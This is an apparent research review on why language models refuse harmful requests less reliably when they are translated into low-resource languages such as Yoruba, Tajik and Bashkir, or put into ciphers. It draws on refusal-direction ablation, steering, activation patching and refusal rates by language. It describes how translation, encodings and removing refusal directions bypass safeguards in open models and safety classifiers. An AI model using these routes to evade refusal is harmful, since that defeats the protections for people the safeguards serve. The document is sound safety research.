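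The lean towards English is at least partly real, however. *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?* (2025) reports that steering vectors made from English text controlled a model's output in other languages better than vectors made from those languages. Steering changes what the model does, so a quirk of the logit lens can't explain this result. Models trained mostly on English do seem to be biased towards it, but this bias doesn't seem to be why translations converge.

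### Do later layers use the shared meaning?

Similar states can have different effects. In *Separating Tongue from Thought*, Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024) used activation patching to test whether Llama-2-7B uses what the states share across languages. The model had to translate the word for "book" from German into Italian in one run, and the word for "lemon" from French into Chinese in another. The researchers copied the state at the last token of the first prompt into the second run, one layer at a time.

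| Layer of the copied state | What the model then produced |
|---|---|
| 0 to 11 | "Lemon" in Chinese, as if nothing had changed |
| 12 to 16 | "Lemon" in Italian |
| 17 to 31 | "Book" in Italian |

The output language thus reaches the last token several layers before the concept does, and the experimenters could change one without the other. This still left open whether the concept itself was shared or came in a separate version for each language. Dumas and colleagues reasoned that if a word's state is the sum of a concept part z(C) and a language part z(ℓ), then averaging it over k languages gives

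z(C) + (1/k) × (sum of the k language parts).

Averaging a concept's representations across languages preserves the concept but blurs the language-specific parts. If each language represented the concept differently, the model could not use the average.

Researchers averaged a model's internal state for one word over five source languages and inserted it at the position of the word to be translated. The model produced the right Chinese word with a higher probability than when the state came from a single language. Averaging over different prompts in the same pair of languages brought no such gain, so the improvement did not come just from averaging out noise between prompts. Five other models, including Llama-2-70B and Llama-3-8B, also did better with the average across languages. This is the best evidence that later layers use a common representation, but it concerns single, mostly concrete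 words. A harmful request also involves an intention and a relation between several concepts, which might converge later or less completely.

Wu and colleagues found a similar effect on longer text. They took the difference between Llama-3's internal states for "Good" and "Bad" and added it to the model's states while it continued Spanish or Chinese text. The English pair changed the sentiment of the continuation about as well as the corresponding pair in the text's own language.

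Commercial models may work similarly. When Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, gives the opposite of "small" in English, French or Chinese, many of the same features are active in all three languages. Replacing its antonym features with synonym features taken from an English prompt makes it give a synonym in the language of the original prompt. The replacement has to be about six times as strong as the normal activation, which suggests that these features are only part of the mechanism. The shared features also favor English, often promoting English output words more directly than words in other languages.

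### Why a peak in clustering is not a full merger

The requests in the silhouette example can be points on a plane, where the first coordinate represents what the user wants and the second represents the language. English soup is at (0, 0), Welsh soup at (0, 1), English trains at (4, 0) and Welsh trains at (4, 1). Every point has a silhouette score of about 0.75 when the points are grouped by request, but the second coordinate still separates English from Welsh perfectly. A high score for this grouping means that differences in meaning are larger than differences in language. The language differences may remain, and any later layer can use them.

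Real models retain information about the language of the input. Martins and Dunn (2026), in *Where Are Language-Specific Features Represented in Multilingual LLMs?*, ran 400,000 sentences from the European Parliament through Llama 3.2 1B in Portuguese, Spanish and French. They computed the mean state for each language and checked which mean each sentence was closest to. At layers 1, 8 and 16 of 16, 98 to 99 percent of the Portuguese and Spanish sentences were closest to their own language's mean. *How Language Directions Align with Token Geometry in Multilingual LLMs* (2025) reports that simple probes identified the language with over 90 percent accuracy in six models, at every layer after the initial token vectors.

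Martins and Dunn conclude that language outweighs content in every layer. Their test supports a weaker claim, because averaging over many sentences cancels the content and leaves mainly the language. In the four-point example, the English mean is (2, 0) and the Welsh mean is (2, 1). Each request is closer to the mean of its own language than to the other mean, even though it is much closer to its translation than to the other request in its language. Harrasse and colleagues found the usual rise in multilingual features in the middle layers of the same Llama model. The two results are compatible if the middle layers contain a shared component for meaning and a smaller, separate component for language.

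Training can shrink the language component. *Cross-Lingual Generalization and Compression* (2025) reports that early in the training of BLOOM-560M, a probe could identify the language about equally well at every layer. Later in training, the probe became less accurate at the middle layers but not at the final layers, which have to produce words in the right language. This moves the model closer to a language-neutral space, but the evidence as a whole fits a partial overlap better. Refusal could therefore still depend on the language of a request, even at the layer where its meaning is most widely shared.

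Some similarity measures would show convergence even where two languages can't share any components. *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (2026) compared models each trained on a single language, using centered kernel alignment, the measure that Mitra and Kumar recommend. Correctly matched translations scored 0.39 to 0.58 higher than shuffled ones when the English model was paired with a model of Tagalog, Swahili, Northern Uzbek or Amharic. The models share no weights, so no component could respond to both languages. A high score therefore doesn't establish that one refusal mechanism could serve two languages. The silhouette score is a stricter test because translations have to lie close together in the same space. Patching is stricter still because the model has to be able to use the state it receives.

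### What changes the depth

The tokenizer, which splits text into tokens, has a measurable effect on depth. von Rad, Stenetorp and Lu (2026), in *Alignment without Transfer*, trained models with 1 billion parameters and 16 layers that differed only in their languages and tokenizers. Every tokenizer had the same number of entries, but some had to cover 419 languages and others 20, five or just two. At each layer, the measure was the share of sentences that were closer to their own translation than to any other, in both directions. For English and German, the first layer to reach 90 percent was:

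| Languages covered by the tokenizer | First layer at 90 percent |
|---|---|
| 419 | 13 |
| 20 | 12 |
| 5 | 11 |
| 2 | 10 |

A likely reason is that a tokenizer covering many languages splits words into smaller pieces, which the model has to reassemble before it can process their meaning. In Harrasse and colleagues' models, the first layers, up to layer 3, mostly reassembled Arabic words.

Models whose languages converged earlier did not gain more from bilingual training. von Rad and colleagues compared each bilingual model with a model trained on one language alone, and found that the benefit or harm from adding the second language hardly depended on the tokenizer. The average effect of each tokenizer was within half a percentage point of the overall mean. Moving convergence to an earlier layer can leave other aspects of a model's behaviour unchanged, which is a reason not to assume that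 it would change refusal.

Languages with little training text converge less. *Multilinguality of Large Language Models From a Structural Perspective* (2026) found that German, Japanese, Chinese and Indonesian formed a cluster in multilingual models, while Aranese, Guarani and Jinghpaw lay further away. Aranese was the closest of these three and the most similar to English. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) tracked a direction associated with the model's usual assistant character. The direction's similarity to its English version rose through the middle layers in every language group, and the gap between groups narrowed, but low-resource languages stayed behind at every depth.

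The effect of model size is less clear. The 4-layer models of Harrasse and colleagues did not show the rise and fall in shared features, so a network may need a minimum depth for it. Claude 3.5 Haiku shares more features between languages than a smaller model from the same company, especially between languages with different scripts. But *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar* (2026), which traced how models make verbs agree with their subjects, found no steady relation between parameter count and how similar the computation was across languages.

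Llama-3.1-8B represents the meaning of a typical translation by about layer 14. If it behaves like Llama-3-8B, whether it refuses can still change for several layers after that, so most translations should converge in time to influence refusal. However, the layer 14 figure is an average over languages, and a request in a language the model handles poorly may converge later or never fully converge.

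## Why do models answer translated requests that they refuse in English?

In most widely spoken languages, models seldom answer requests that they refuse in English. Many refuse harmful requests in French or Russian about as often as in English, which fits the evidence that a model's internal representations of translations usually converge early enough to influence refusal. The large drops in refusal occur in languages with little training text, such as Yoruba and Tajik, where some open models refuse hardly any harmful requests.

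Researchers explain these failures in two ways. The first is that the model doesn't separate harmful from harmless requests clearly enough in the other language, so the signal that should trigger refusal is faint. The second, the weak-link explanation, is that the model detects the harm, but a later step fails to turn that into a refusal.

### How large is the gap?

In 2023, Yong and colleagues showed that translating requests into low-resource languages could bypass GPT-4's safeguards, according to *SomaliBench Eval* (2026). The most detailed figures for open models come from *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025). They used Google Translate to translate English requests into 13 other languages, creating a dataset called PolyRefuse, and gave three models 572 harmful requests in each language. A separate model, WildGuard, then labeled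 each reply as a refusal or not.

| Harmful requests not refused | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.9% | 9.6% | 0.4% |
| German | 3.5% | 13.5% | 1.4% |
| Chinese | 11.9% | 14.9% | 3.1% |
| Thai | 10.0% | 21.0% | 4.5% |
| Japanese | 25.0% | 22.2% | 5.4% |
| Korean | 29.2% | 23.4% | 7.9% |
| Yoruba | 82.9% | 74.0% | 56.6% |
| Arabic, Dutch, French, Italian, Polish, Russian, Spanish | 2.3–9.1% | 8.7–16.3% | 1.0–3.8% |

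Yoruba is a clear outlier. But the amount of training text can't fully explain the failures to refuse, because Japanese and Korean have plenty of it and Llama still failed to refuse at least a quarter of the requests in those languages.

The Yoruba figures probably overstate the danger somewhat. WildGuard's compliance rate includes every reply that isn't a refusal, even confused or irrelevant ones. Some requests may also have lost their harmful meaning in translation. Wang and colleagues translated the requests back into English and scored how close they were in meaning to the originals. Yoruba scored 72 out of 100, while the ten other languages they report scored between 82 and 91.

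Other evaluations had similar results. *AfriGuard* (2026) reports low refusal rates for unsafe prompts in most African languages, with Amharic and Swahili as partial exceptions. The models refused more often when given English translations of the same prompts, so the content of the prompts doesn't explain the difference. In *LSR* (2026), Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash refused about 90 percent of harmful prompts in English, 55 percent in Yoruba, 50 percent in Igbo, 40 percent in Hausa and 35 percent in Igala. With only 14 prompts per language, a single reply changes a rate by about seven points, so the ranking of the four West African languages is unreliable. But the drop from English to the four combined is hard to attribute to chance.

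Attack success rates in low-resource languages vary widely between models. In *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (2026), they averaged 37.2 percent for Mistral-Nemo and 1.2 percent for GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI. The 70B Llama model scored much higher than the 8B version for correctness in these languages (4.01 against 2.67 on a five-point scale), yet their attack success rates were nearly the same, at 17.9 and 18.5 percent. Evidently, a model doesn't become safer just by getting better at a language. The comparison may hide some progress, though, because when a more competent model fails to refuse, a judge is more likely to count its answer as a successful attack.

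For the strongest commercial models, the best public figures by language come from system cards, in which developers publish their safety test results. In its April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic reports how often three models responded to harmful requests without helping with the harm. Mythos Preview did so 97.6 percent of the time in English and 97.5 to 98.1 percent in Arabic, Chinese, French, Hindi, Korean and Russian. Claude Opus 4.6 had its lowest rate in English, at 98.4 percent, compared with 99.2 to 99.7 percent in the other six languages.

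A little of that advantage reflects general caution. Opus 4.6 refused 1.1 percent of harmless requests in Hindi and 0.4 percent in English. Subtracting these rates from the refusal rates for harmful requests leaves a rough gap of 98.5 points in Hindi and 98.0 in English, so the model is still no worse at telling harmful requests from harmless ones in Hindi.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, dated September, covers the same seven languages but pools their results. Fable 5.1 responded harmlessly to 94.7 percent of harmful requests without a system prompt and to 99.5 percent with the one used on Anthropic's consumer site. For languages with this much training text, the gap in Anthropic's models had therefore more or less closed by April 2026. Neither card covers a low-resource language, so these figures can't show whether the models refuse reliably in Yoruba or Tajik.

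### One refusal direction for many languages

Wang and colleagues' main result counts against one possible explanation for the gap, that each language has its own refusal mechanism and safety training in English leaves the others undeveloped. They used Arditi and colleagues' method to compute a refusal direction for each language, then tested whether the direction from one language controlled refusal in the others.

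Removing the English refusal direction raised compliance in every language tested, in models from the Yi, Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Gemma 2 families. Removing directions derived from German, Chinese or Thai worked just as well in the three main models, with compliance close to or above 90 percent in all the languages in which the models normally refuse. Adding a direction lowered compliance. In Gemma-2-9B, adding the English direction reduced it to zero in most languages, but only from 58 to 28 percent in Yoruba.

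The refusal directions transfer across languages because they are nearly parallel. Their similarity peaks around layer 12 in Llama-3.1-8B and around layers 15 to 19 in Qwen2.5-7B. The semantic bottleneck, where translations cluster best by meaning, is at layer 14 in Llama and layer 19 in Qwen. Both models therefore have a shared refusal signal at or before the bottleneck, which is hard to reconcile with the late-meaning explanation.

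Wang and colleagues excluded harmful requests that the model wasn't inclined to refuse, so their directions describe translations the model already tended to refuse. The model could process the requests it answers in a different way.

To explain those requests, Wang and colleagues used the silhouette score again, this time to measure how well the model separates harmful from harmless requests at the layer where they extracted the refusal direction. In Llama-3.1-8B, the score was 0.496 for English, 0.241 for Thai, 0.227 for Chinese and 0.218 for German. The harmful requests that the model answered lay between the two groups. When the researchers shifted the states of these requests towards those of refused ones, no model still answered more than 25 percent of them in any language. Wang and colleagues conclude that languages share the refusal direction, but that requests in languages other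 than English often don't lie far enough along it to be refused.

Yoruba doesn't fit this explanation well. Its silhouette score in Llama-3.1-8B was 0.317, better than German's, yet the model failed to refuse 82.9 percent of harmful requests in Yoruba and 3.5 percent in German. Yoruba also scored higher than German in Qwen2.5-7B. It had the lowest score of the languages compared only in Gemma-2-9B. Wang and colleagues respond that harmful Yoruba requests form a compact group that still lies close to the harmless ones. Compact groups can have a good silhouette score even when they are close together.

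This response saves the account but changes it. Suppose a model refuses whenever a state's component along the refusal direction exceeds 5. In English, harmless requests have values around 0 and harmful ones around 10, with considerable scatter. In another language, harmless requests are also around 0, but harmful ones are tightly grouped around 3. A probe could separate harmful from harmless requests in that language almost perfectly, yet the model would refuse none of them. Refusal in this example depends on the absolute strength of the signal, which a probe or a silhouette score can miss.

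### Languages with very little training text

Yoruba was the only clearly low-resource language in PolyRefuse, so it might not have been typical. In *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, Ivanova (2026) repeated the procedure on Qwen2.5-14B, which has 48 layers, and added three more low-resource languages: Belarusian, Bashkir (a Turkic language of Russia) and Tajik (a close relative of Persian).

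| Language | Harmful requests not refused | Separation of harmful from harmless (silhouette) |
|---|---|---|
| English | 4.9% | 0.356 |
| Belarusian | 24.7% | 0.169 |
| Yoruba | 61.5% | 0.085 |
| Bashkir | 87.9% | 0.046 |
| Tajik | 92.0% | 0.065 |

The faint-signal account fits much better here. Separation falls as compliance rises, with only Bashkir and Tajik out of order, and Yoruba falls where the account predicts. The two studies used different models and layers, so their scores aren't directly comparable. Still, the contrast shows that a language's separation score depends a good deal on the model.

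Adding the English refusal direction cut compliance from 25 to 1 percent in Belarusian, so a faint refusal signal could explain the failures there. In Bashkir compliance fell only to 41 percent, and in Tajik to 43 percent. The later layers can therefore turn an English signal into a refusal in these two languages, but they did so for only about half of the requests the model had previously answered. Those layers may respond poorly when the request is in Tajik, or the requests may start so far from the point of refusal that the added vector was too short. A test with larger additions could distinguish the two explanations.

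Removing directions is harder to interpret, because a model that already complies with 92 percent of requests can't get much worse. Ivanova corrects for this ceiling by asking what share of the remaining room for compliance an intervention used up:

Δ = (compliance after − compliance before) / (1 − compliance before).

Removing the English direction raised compliance in Tajik from 92.0 to 99.1 percent. That is only seven points, but there were only eight to gain, so Δ is 0.89. Her formula and reported rates give these values for some of the other combinations:

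| Direction removed | Language of the requests | Compliance before | Compliance after | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | Bashkir | 87.9% | 97.7% | 0.81 |
| Belarusian | English | 4.9% | 93.2% | 0.93 |
| Belarusian | Bashkir | 87.9% | 89.5% | 0.13 |
| Tajik | English | 4.9% | 33.2% | 0.30 |
| Tajik | Belarusian | 24.7% | 71.9% | 0.63 |
| Tajik | Tajik | 92.0% | 92.0% | 0.00 |
| Bashkir | English | 4.9% | 5.9% | 0.01 |
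| Bashkir | Belarusian | 24.7% | 43.9% | 0.25 |
| Bashkir | Bashkir | 87.9% | 72.2% | −1.30 |

Ivanova concludes that refusal directions transfer well from languages in which the model refuses at least fairly reliably, and that directions from Bashkir and Tajik don't reliably control refusal in any language. The first claim is well supported, but the second is too strong for Tajik, whose direction produced almost two thirds of the possible change in refusal in Belarusian and almost a third in English. Removing the Bashkir direction from Bashkir requests also had a clear effect, but it increased refusals instead of reducing them.

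The correction magnifies noise when compliance is already high, because it then divides by a small number. For the Belarusian direction and Bashkir requests, the 95 percent interval for compliance runs from 86.9 to 92.1 percent, which includes the starting value of 87.9 percent, so a Δ of 0.13 could easily be noise.

Ivanova took the English direction from layer 30, next to this model's semantic bottleneck at layer 29. At layer 30, the Bashkir direction was almost perpendicular to the English one, with a cosine of about −0.01. The two were most similar at layers 35 to 40, much as the late-meaning explanation predicts for a language the model handles poorly. For Tajik, however, the similarity peaked early, at layers 20 to 25, and Tajik had the highest compliance of all. Late formation of meaning might contribute to the failures in Bashkir, but it can't explain those in Tajik.

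The model may never have represented the meaning of some of these requests. In Belarusian, it failed to refuse 24 percent of harmful requests, but its attack success rate was 16 percent, so about a third of the replies that weren't refusals didn't give a harmful answer. That share might well be larger in Bashkir and Tajik. The translations are another source of uncertainty, because Ivanova doesn't speak the three languages and checked them through her knowledge of Russian, Turkish and Persian. She was least confident about Bashkir.

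### Harm that the model detects but doesn't refuse

The strongest evidence for a weak link comes from Sarvam-30B, an open model designed for English and the major languages of India, which Kompella and Mahajan (2026) studied in *Decided Upstream, Written Late*. The model writes out its reasoning before answering. It has 19 layers, numbered 0 to 18, and uses a mixture-of-experts design, in which each layer after the first contains 128 alternative feed-forward blocks, called experts, and a token passes through only a few of them. The test set contained 100 harmful requests, each with a closely matched harmless one, in English, Hindi, Bengali, Punjabi, Tamil and Malayalam.

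Sarvam-30B's middle layers carry little information about the language of the input. A probe identified the language 99.6 percent of the time at layer 1, 40 percent at layer 11 and 96 percent at layer 18. Guessing would be right 17 percent of the time. At layer 11, the harm directions of the five Indian languages had cosine similarities of about 0.90 with the English direction and 0.95 with one another. Each direction is the difference between two averages, so the component that all states share cancels out and doesn't inflate these similarities.

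The model represents harm in much the same way in all six languages, but less strongly outside English. The distance between its average internal states for harmful and harmless requests was 37.4 in English and 22 to 25 in the Indian languages, roughly 60 to 67 percent as large. Probes for harm were about seven points more accurate in English.

Kompella and Mahajan then tested whether this harm signal affects refusal. They added the harm direction at layer 10 for harmful Indian-language requests that the model had answered. When they added it in a single forward pass, refusal words became more probable at layer 10, according to the logit lens, but this gain had mostly faded by layer 14 and was gone by the output. Adding the direction again for every token the model generated restored refusal in 65 percent of cases. The same treatment made the model refuse 4 percent of harmless requests. A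 random direction of the same size restored refusal in about 13 percent of harmful requests.

Steering became less effective at later layers, restoring refusal in 93 percent of cases at layer 8, 80 percent at layer 10, 47 percent at layer 12 and 29 percent at layer 14. Kompella and Mahajan infer that the model commits to refusing or answering around layers 11 and 12. "Commits" is a little strong because the decline is gradual, but most of the harm direction's influence is clearly gone by layer 14.

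If harm becomes readable in slightly later layers when a request is translated, that delay is unlikely to explain why Sarvam-30B fails to refuse, because the model reasons in writing before it answers. Even when the request is in an Indian language, 90 to 95 percent of the characters in its reasoning are in the basic Latin set, which suggests that it mostly reasons in English. By the time it answers, it has in effect processed an English discussion of the request. If it answered in one pass, a small delay in a Hindi request might be enough to prevent refusal, because harm becomes readable in the same middle layers where steering starts to lose its effect.

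Processing later in the network looks quite different from the detection of harm. Kompella and Mahajan compared internal states from replies that refused with states from replies that complied. The difference between them was nearly perpendicular to the harm direction at every layer, with cosines no larger than 0.10. Its length grew from 2.2 at layer 4 to 13.7 at layer 11 and 81.7 at layer 18, though some of this growth is expected because the residual stream generally gets longer with depth. Steering along the harm direction produced refusals, so the layers in between must convert the harm signal into the refusal signal.

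The study offers a possible reason why this conversion works less well outside English. For each language, Kompella and Mahajan listed the ten experts in a layer whose use was most closely associated with harmful requests. They measured the overlap between two lists as the number of experts on both divided by the number on either. Two lists that share six experts, for instance, have an overlap of 6/14, or 0.43. That was the average overlap between English and the Indian languages at layer 11. At layer 18 it was 0.03, no higher than chance. Safety training in English may therefore have strengthened late experts that requests in Hindi or Tamil hardly use. This evidence is correlational, because the researchers didn't swap experts between languages to see whether refusal followed.

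An experiment on the last layer supports the weak-link explanation more directly. The attention step in that layer, layer 18, pushes against refusal. Halving its output made the model refuse 54 percent of the harmful requests it had previously answered, but only one of 35 harmless requests. If the change had made the model more likely to refuse any request, it should have refused more of the harmless ones too. For many harmful requests, the model seems to have partly prepared a refusal that the last attention step then outweighed.

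Kompella and Mahajan repeated part of the analysis on Qwen3-30B-A3B, another mixture-of-experts model. It complied with 28 percent of harmful requests in the Indian languages and 7 percent in English. The overlap between experts again peaked in the middle layers and fell to chance by the output, and some late components again promoted refusal while others suppressed it. But the version they tested doesn't write out its reasoning, so they couldn't use it to test the claim that Sarvam-30B builds its refusals over many generated tokens. Some of the samples were also small, and the results depend on an automatic judge.

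### Faint signal or weak link?

The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, partly because the researchers measured different things. Zhao and colleagues found that a model's activations at the end of an instruction mostly reflect whether the instruction is harmful, while those at the formatting tokens after it reflect whether the model will refuse. Wang and colleagues measured activations at those later tokens, which they describe as "downstream" of the point where the model identifies harm. Their data can't show whether poor separation there means that the model failed to detect the harm, or that it detected the harm but didn't pass the information on.

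Kompella and Mahajan reject the idea that Sarvam-30B fails to detect harm, but their figures are compatible with a faint harm signal. Refused and answered requests differed along the harm direction by as much as 0.95 standard deviations, at layer 9. They call this difference weak, but it is large by the usual statistical conventions. Refused requests tended to have a stronger harm signal, and strengthening the signal restored refusal. Steering along the refusal direction worked in at most one of five attempts. If the only problem were a weak link between detecting harm and refusing, that steering should have worked better than strengthening the harm signal.

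Sarvam-30B therefore seems to answer harmful requests in Indian languages for two reasons. Its harm signal is around two thirds as strong as in English, and its later layers, which seem to suit English better, often fail to turn that signal into a refusal. A decisive test would be to raise the harm signal of a Hindi request to exactly its English level. If the model then refused Hindi requests as often as English ones, the weaker signal would explain the whole difference. Any remaining gap would be due to the later layers.

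*Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) argues for the weak-link explanation across a wider range of languages. It covers 23 languages and three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, none of which is a mixture of experts. Together with the Sarvam-30B results, these findings suggest that weak links occur in models both with and without a mixture-of-experts architecture. According to the paper, however, larger models and other languages may work differently.

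The cause most likely depends on how well a model knows the language. If it knows the language well, as Llama-3.1-8B presumably knows Japanese and Korean, it should have little trouble understanding the request, so a failure to refuse points to a weak link between recognizing harm and refusing. In Qwen2.5-14B, the harm signal for Bashkir and Tajik is faint, and even a strong signal from English produces refusals only about half the time. In those languages, the model probably has both a weak harm signal and a weak link from that signal to refusal, and it probably also has trouble understanding the requests.

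This interpretation rests on comparisons between different models, and the most direct test of it is missing. Ivanova examined Bashkir and Tajik at the formatting tokens, where refusal forms. If a harm probe trained on English also worked at the last token of Tajik requests, the weak-link explanation would extend to languages with very little training text. Yoruba in Llama-3.1-8B would be a good place to start, because the model separates harmful from harmless requests better in Yoruba than in German, yet refuses fewer than one fifth of the harmful Yoruba requests.

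## Is the meaning of an encoded request recovered too late to be refused?

The late-meaning explanation is most plausible for encoded requests. Unlike a translated request, which uses words the model saw in training, an enciphered one consists of strings of letters that have no meaning until the model decodes them. If decoding takes too many layers, the model might recover the request's meaning only after the layers that determine whether it refuses.

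Frank tested this idea most directly in *How Alignment Routes* (April 2026, since revised). He found that a cipher removes most of the early signal that normally starts a refusal. But he didn't establish that the models ever understood the enciphered requests, and other studies suggest that models of this size often can't read ciphers at all.

### How a refusal starts in plain text

According to Frank, refusal begins in the middle layers, where the model's internal state represents a prompt as harmful or politically sensitive. A single attention head, which he calls the gate, detects this and adds a small signal to the residual stream. Amplifier heads in later layers strengthen the signal until a refusal becomes likely.

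In Qwen3-8B, the gate attends mostly to the sensitive word in a sensitive prompt and to punctuation in a harmless one. The amplifiers attend to formatting tokens and don't process the content again. If this is the only route to refusal, a meaning that forms after the gate can't trigger a refusal, even though many layers remain.

Frank used 120 prompt pairs, each matching a sensitive prompt with a harmless one of similar structure. For Phi-4-mini and Gemma-2-2B, the sensitive prompts were harmful requests. For Qwen3-8B, they were questions on topics that are politically sensitive in China, so the Qwen results concern censorship, which may work differently from refusal of harmful requests.

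| | Qwen3-8B | Phi-4-mini | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layers (counted from 0) | 36 | 32 | 26 |
| Gate | Layer 17, head 17 | Layer 13, head 7 | Layer 13, head 2 |
| Later heads that weakened without the gate | 5 of 6 tested, in layers 22 and 23 | 3 of 5 tested, in layers 26 and 29 | 2 of 3 tested, in layers 15 and 16 |
| Effect of swapping the gate's state (necessity) | 1.1% | 3.4% | 8.4% |

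No single method was enough to find these gates. Frank began with output attribution, which measures how strongly each head directly favors refusal words over answer words. In Qwen3-8B, the highest-scoring heads were in layers 28 to 35, and the gate ranked below 150th out of 1,152 heads. Output attribution finds the heads that produce the refusal words, so a head that only triggers the refusal can score very low.

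The next method, directional intervention, changes a head's output along the direction associated with sensitive content:

z′ = z − 5(z · q)q,

where z is the head's output and q is that direction, scaled to length 1. The factor of 5 means that the operation does more than remove the component. A component of 2 becomes −8. Frank then checked whether the reply to the harmless prompt had become more likely after the sensitive one. Heads in layers 22 and 23 had the largest effects, and the gate came sixth.

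Interchange, which is activation patching applied to one head, finally singled out the gate. Let ℓ be the average negative log-probability of each token in the harmless prompt's reply, so that a high value means the reply is unlikely. For a sensitive prompt s and its harmless control c, the two scores are

necessity = [ℓ(s) − ℓ(s, with the head's state from c)] / [ℓ(s) − ℓ(c)]

sufficiency = [ℓ(c, with the head's state from s) − ℓ(c)] / [ℓ(s) − ℓ(c)].

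Suppose ℓ is 3.0 after the sensitive prompt and 1.0 after the control. If swapping one head's state lowers ℓ from 3.0 to 2.978, that head's necessity is 0.022/2, or 1.1 percent. A gate should score above zero on both measures, because its state can start the process as well as sustain it. An amplifier should score mainly on necessity. Qwen's gate scored 1.1 percent for necessity and 0.3 percent for sufficiency, the best combination among the ten heads tested. Frank chose those ten by directional intervention, so a better gate could be among the other 1,142 heads.

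Frank used knockout to test whether later heads depend on the gate, setting the gate's output to zero and measuring the later heads' attribution again. In a check on 20 prompt pairs in Qwen, removing the gate weakened the later heads by 10.5 percent on average. Removing one of ten random heads at similar depths weakened them by 3.9 percent on average and 7.7 percent at most.

These tests are evidence of a trigger, but its effect is small. In Phi-4-mini, human raters still counted 32 of 33 replies as refusals after an intervention on the gate alone. When the intervention covered 26 heads, refusals fell to 14 of 33. In Gemma-2-2B, a similar intervention on groups of heads reduced refusals only from 30 to 29 out of 30, by an automated count.

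In Qwen, swapping the output of the most influential feed-forward steps changed an internal sensitivity score more than swapping the gate did. *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* (2026) reports that after post-training, the feed-forward steps that push towards refusal are concentrated in late layers. If some of those steps respond to harm directly, a meaning recovered late could still lead to refusal without passing through the gate.

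### What changes when the request is in cipher

Frank then gave the three models the sensitive prompts in a substitution cipher. He measured the harm signal (in Qwen, the political-sensitivity signal) with a direction fitted to plain text. He also repeated the interchange test, this time measuring the gate's effect on that signal rather than on the likelihood of a reply.

| | Qwen3-8B | Phi-4-mini | Gemma-2-2B |
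|---|---|---|---|
| Layer where he measured the signal | 35 | 16 | 14 |
| Fall in the signal | 66% | 88% | 70% |
| Fall in the gate's necessity | 70% | 99% | 99% |
| Fall in the gate's sufficiency | 35% | 86% | 86% |

At the gate's layer, enciphered prompts looked much like harmless ones. In a pilot with eight prompts in Qwen, they scored 5.1 at layer 17, while the harmless controls scored 7.3. The models mostly tried to decode the text, according to an automated classification and Frank's inspection of the replies.

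The late-meaning explanation also requires the harm to appear later. The result that best fits this explanation comes from Phi-4-mini, where the harm score of enciphered prompts rose above that of the controls at layers 24 to 29, more than ten layers after the gate.

Qwen shows no comparable recovery. The 66 percent fall was measured at layer 35, the last layer, where the enciphered prompts scored 48.5 and the harmless controls scored 110.5. In the eight-prompt pilot, the score rose from 5.1 at the gate to 47.6 at the last layer, but scores for plain prompts also rise with depth, and the plain versions of those prompts reached 163.8. If Qwen understood the enciphered questions by the end of the prompt, this measurement didn't detect it.

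Qwen's replies also suggest that the cipher did more than hide the sensitivity of a question the model otherwise understood. When Frank used steering to suppress the sensitivity signal in plain prompts to about the level the cipher produced, Qwen answered the questions directly. When given enciphered prompts, it started decoding them instead.

In Phi-4-mini, the cipher cut the gate's contribution to the output by 78 percent, from 0.74 to 0.16. The strongest amplifier in layer 16 lost only 26 percent, and it became more active when Frank knocked out the gate on plain-text requests, so it evidently gets much of its input from elsewhere. Its remaining activity under the cipher didn't produce refusals, so the missing gate signal may be only part of what changed.

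### Does restoring the trigger restore refusal?

To test whether the later layers could still produce a refusal, Frank ran each plain prompt, saved the gate's state at the last token, and inserted it while the model processed the enciphered version. In Phi-4-mini, this raised the number of replies counted as refusals from 0 to 58 out of 120. The later layers can therefore turn the gate's signal into a refusal at least some of the time when the prompt is in cipher.

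This doesn't show that the model understood the request. The inserted state came from a harmful prompt in plain text and already carried a signal towards refusal, so it might make the model refuse any enciphered request, even a harmless one. Repeating the insertion on harmless enciphered requests would test this.

An automated rule identified the refusals, and no human checked its labels. Such labels are risky with encoded text because models sometimes refuse harmless requests just because the format is odd, as Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) report in *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*.

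The same insertion produced no refusals in 120 attempts in Qwen. Inserting the states of three, six or ten heads together also produced none. This null result is weak evidence, because Qwen would have answered most of the questions anyway, which left little refusal to restore. The automated rule had found only 9 refusals among the 120 plain prompts, while two human raters working separately counted 22 and 44. Frank also changed only attention heads, and only at the last token, which left the feed-forward steps and the rest of the prompt unchanged.

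A better test of whether the meaning is recovered too late would add only the missing harm signal and see whether the model then refuses. Frank came close to this when he added the plain-text detection direction to enciphered prompts at strengths of 10 and 20, and the type of reply didn't change. This counts against the late-meaning explanation, although the additions may have been too weak. When he added the direction to harmless plain prompts in Qwen, some topics needed a strength of 50 before most replies became refusals.

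### Late meaning or traces of the cipher?

Frank considers two explanations for the signal that appears after the gate. One is a failure of binding, in which later layers recover at least some of the content but the model doesn't connect it to the harm representation in time for the gate. The other is that the signal comes from processing a cipher. Handling unusual text and preparing a reply could shift the model's state along the harm direction even if the model never represents a harmful request.

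An earlier version of the paper concluded that any encoding which evades early detection bypasses the model's policy. The revised version limits the result to the cipher tested and leaves open whether the late signal reflects recovered meaning. The narrower conclusion is right because Frank compared harmful requests in cipher with harmless requests in plain text, so the two groups differed in format and length as well as in harm.

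Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) show in *Unread or Unenforced?* how misleading a probe can be under these conditions. They studied two open safety classifiers, Llama Guard 3 (8 billion parameters) and WildGuard (7 billion), which judge whether a prompt is safe before an assistant answers it. They trained probes on plain harmful and harmless prompts, then applied them to the same prompts in 19 encodings.

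For one cipher, the probe was probably picking up surface features of the text, since the model that Llama Guard is built on couldn't decode that cipher at all. The probe's results had indicated that Llama Guard represented the harm in 77 of 100 harmful prompts, and Llama Guard let all of them through. At first this looked like strong evidence that representing harm is only weakly linked to blocking it.

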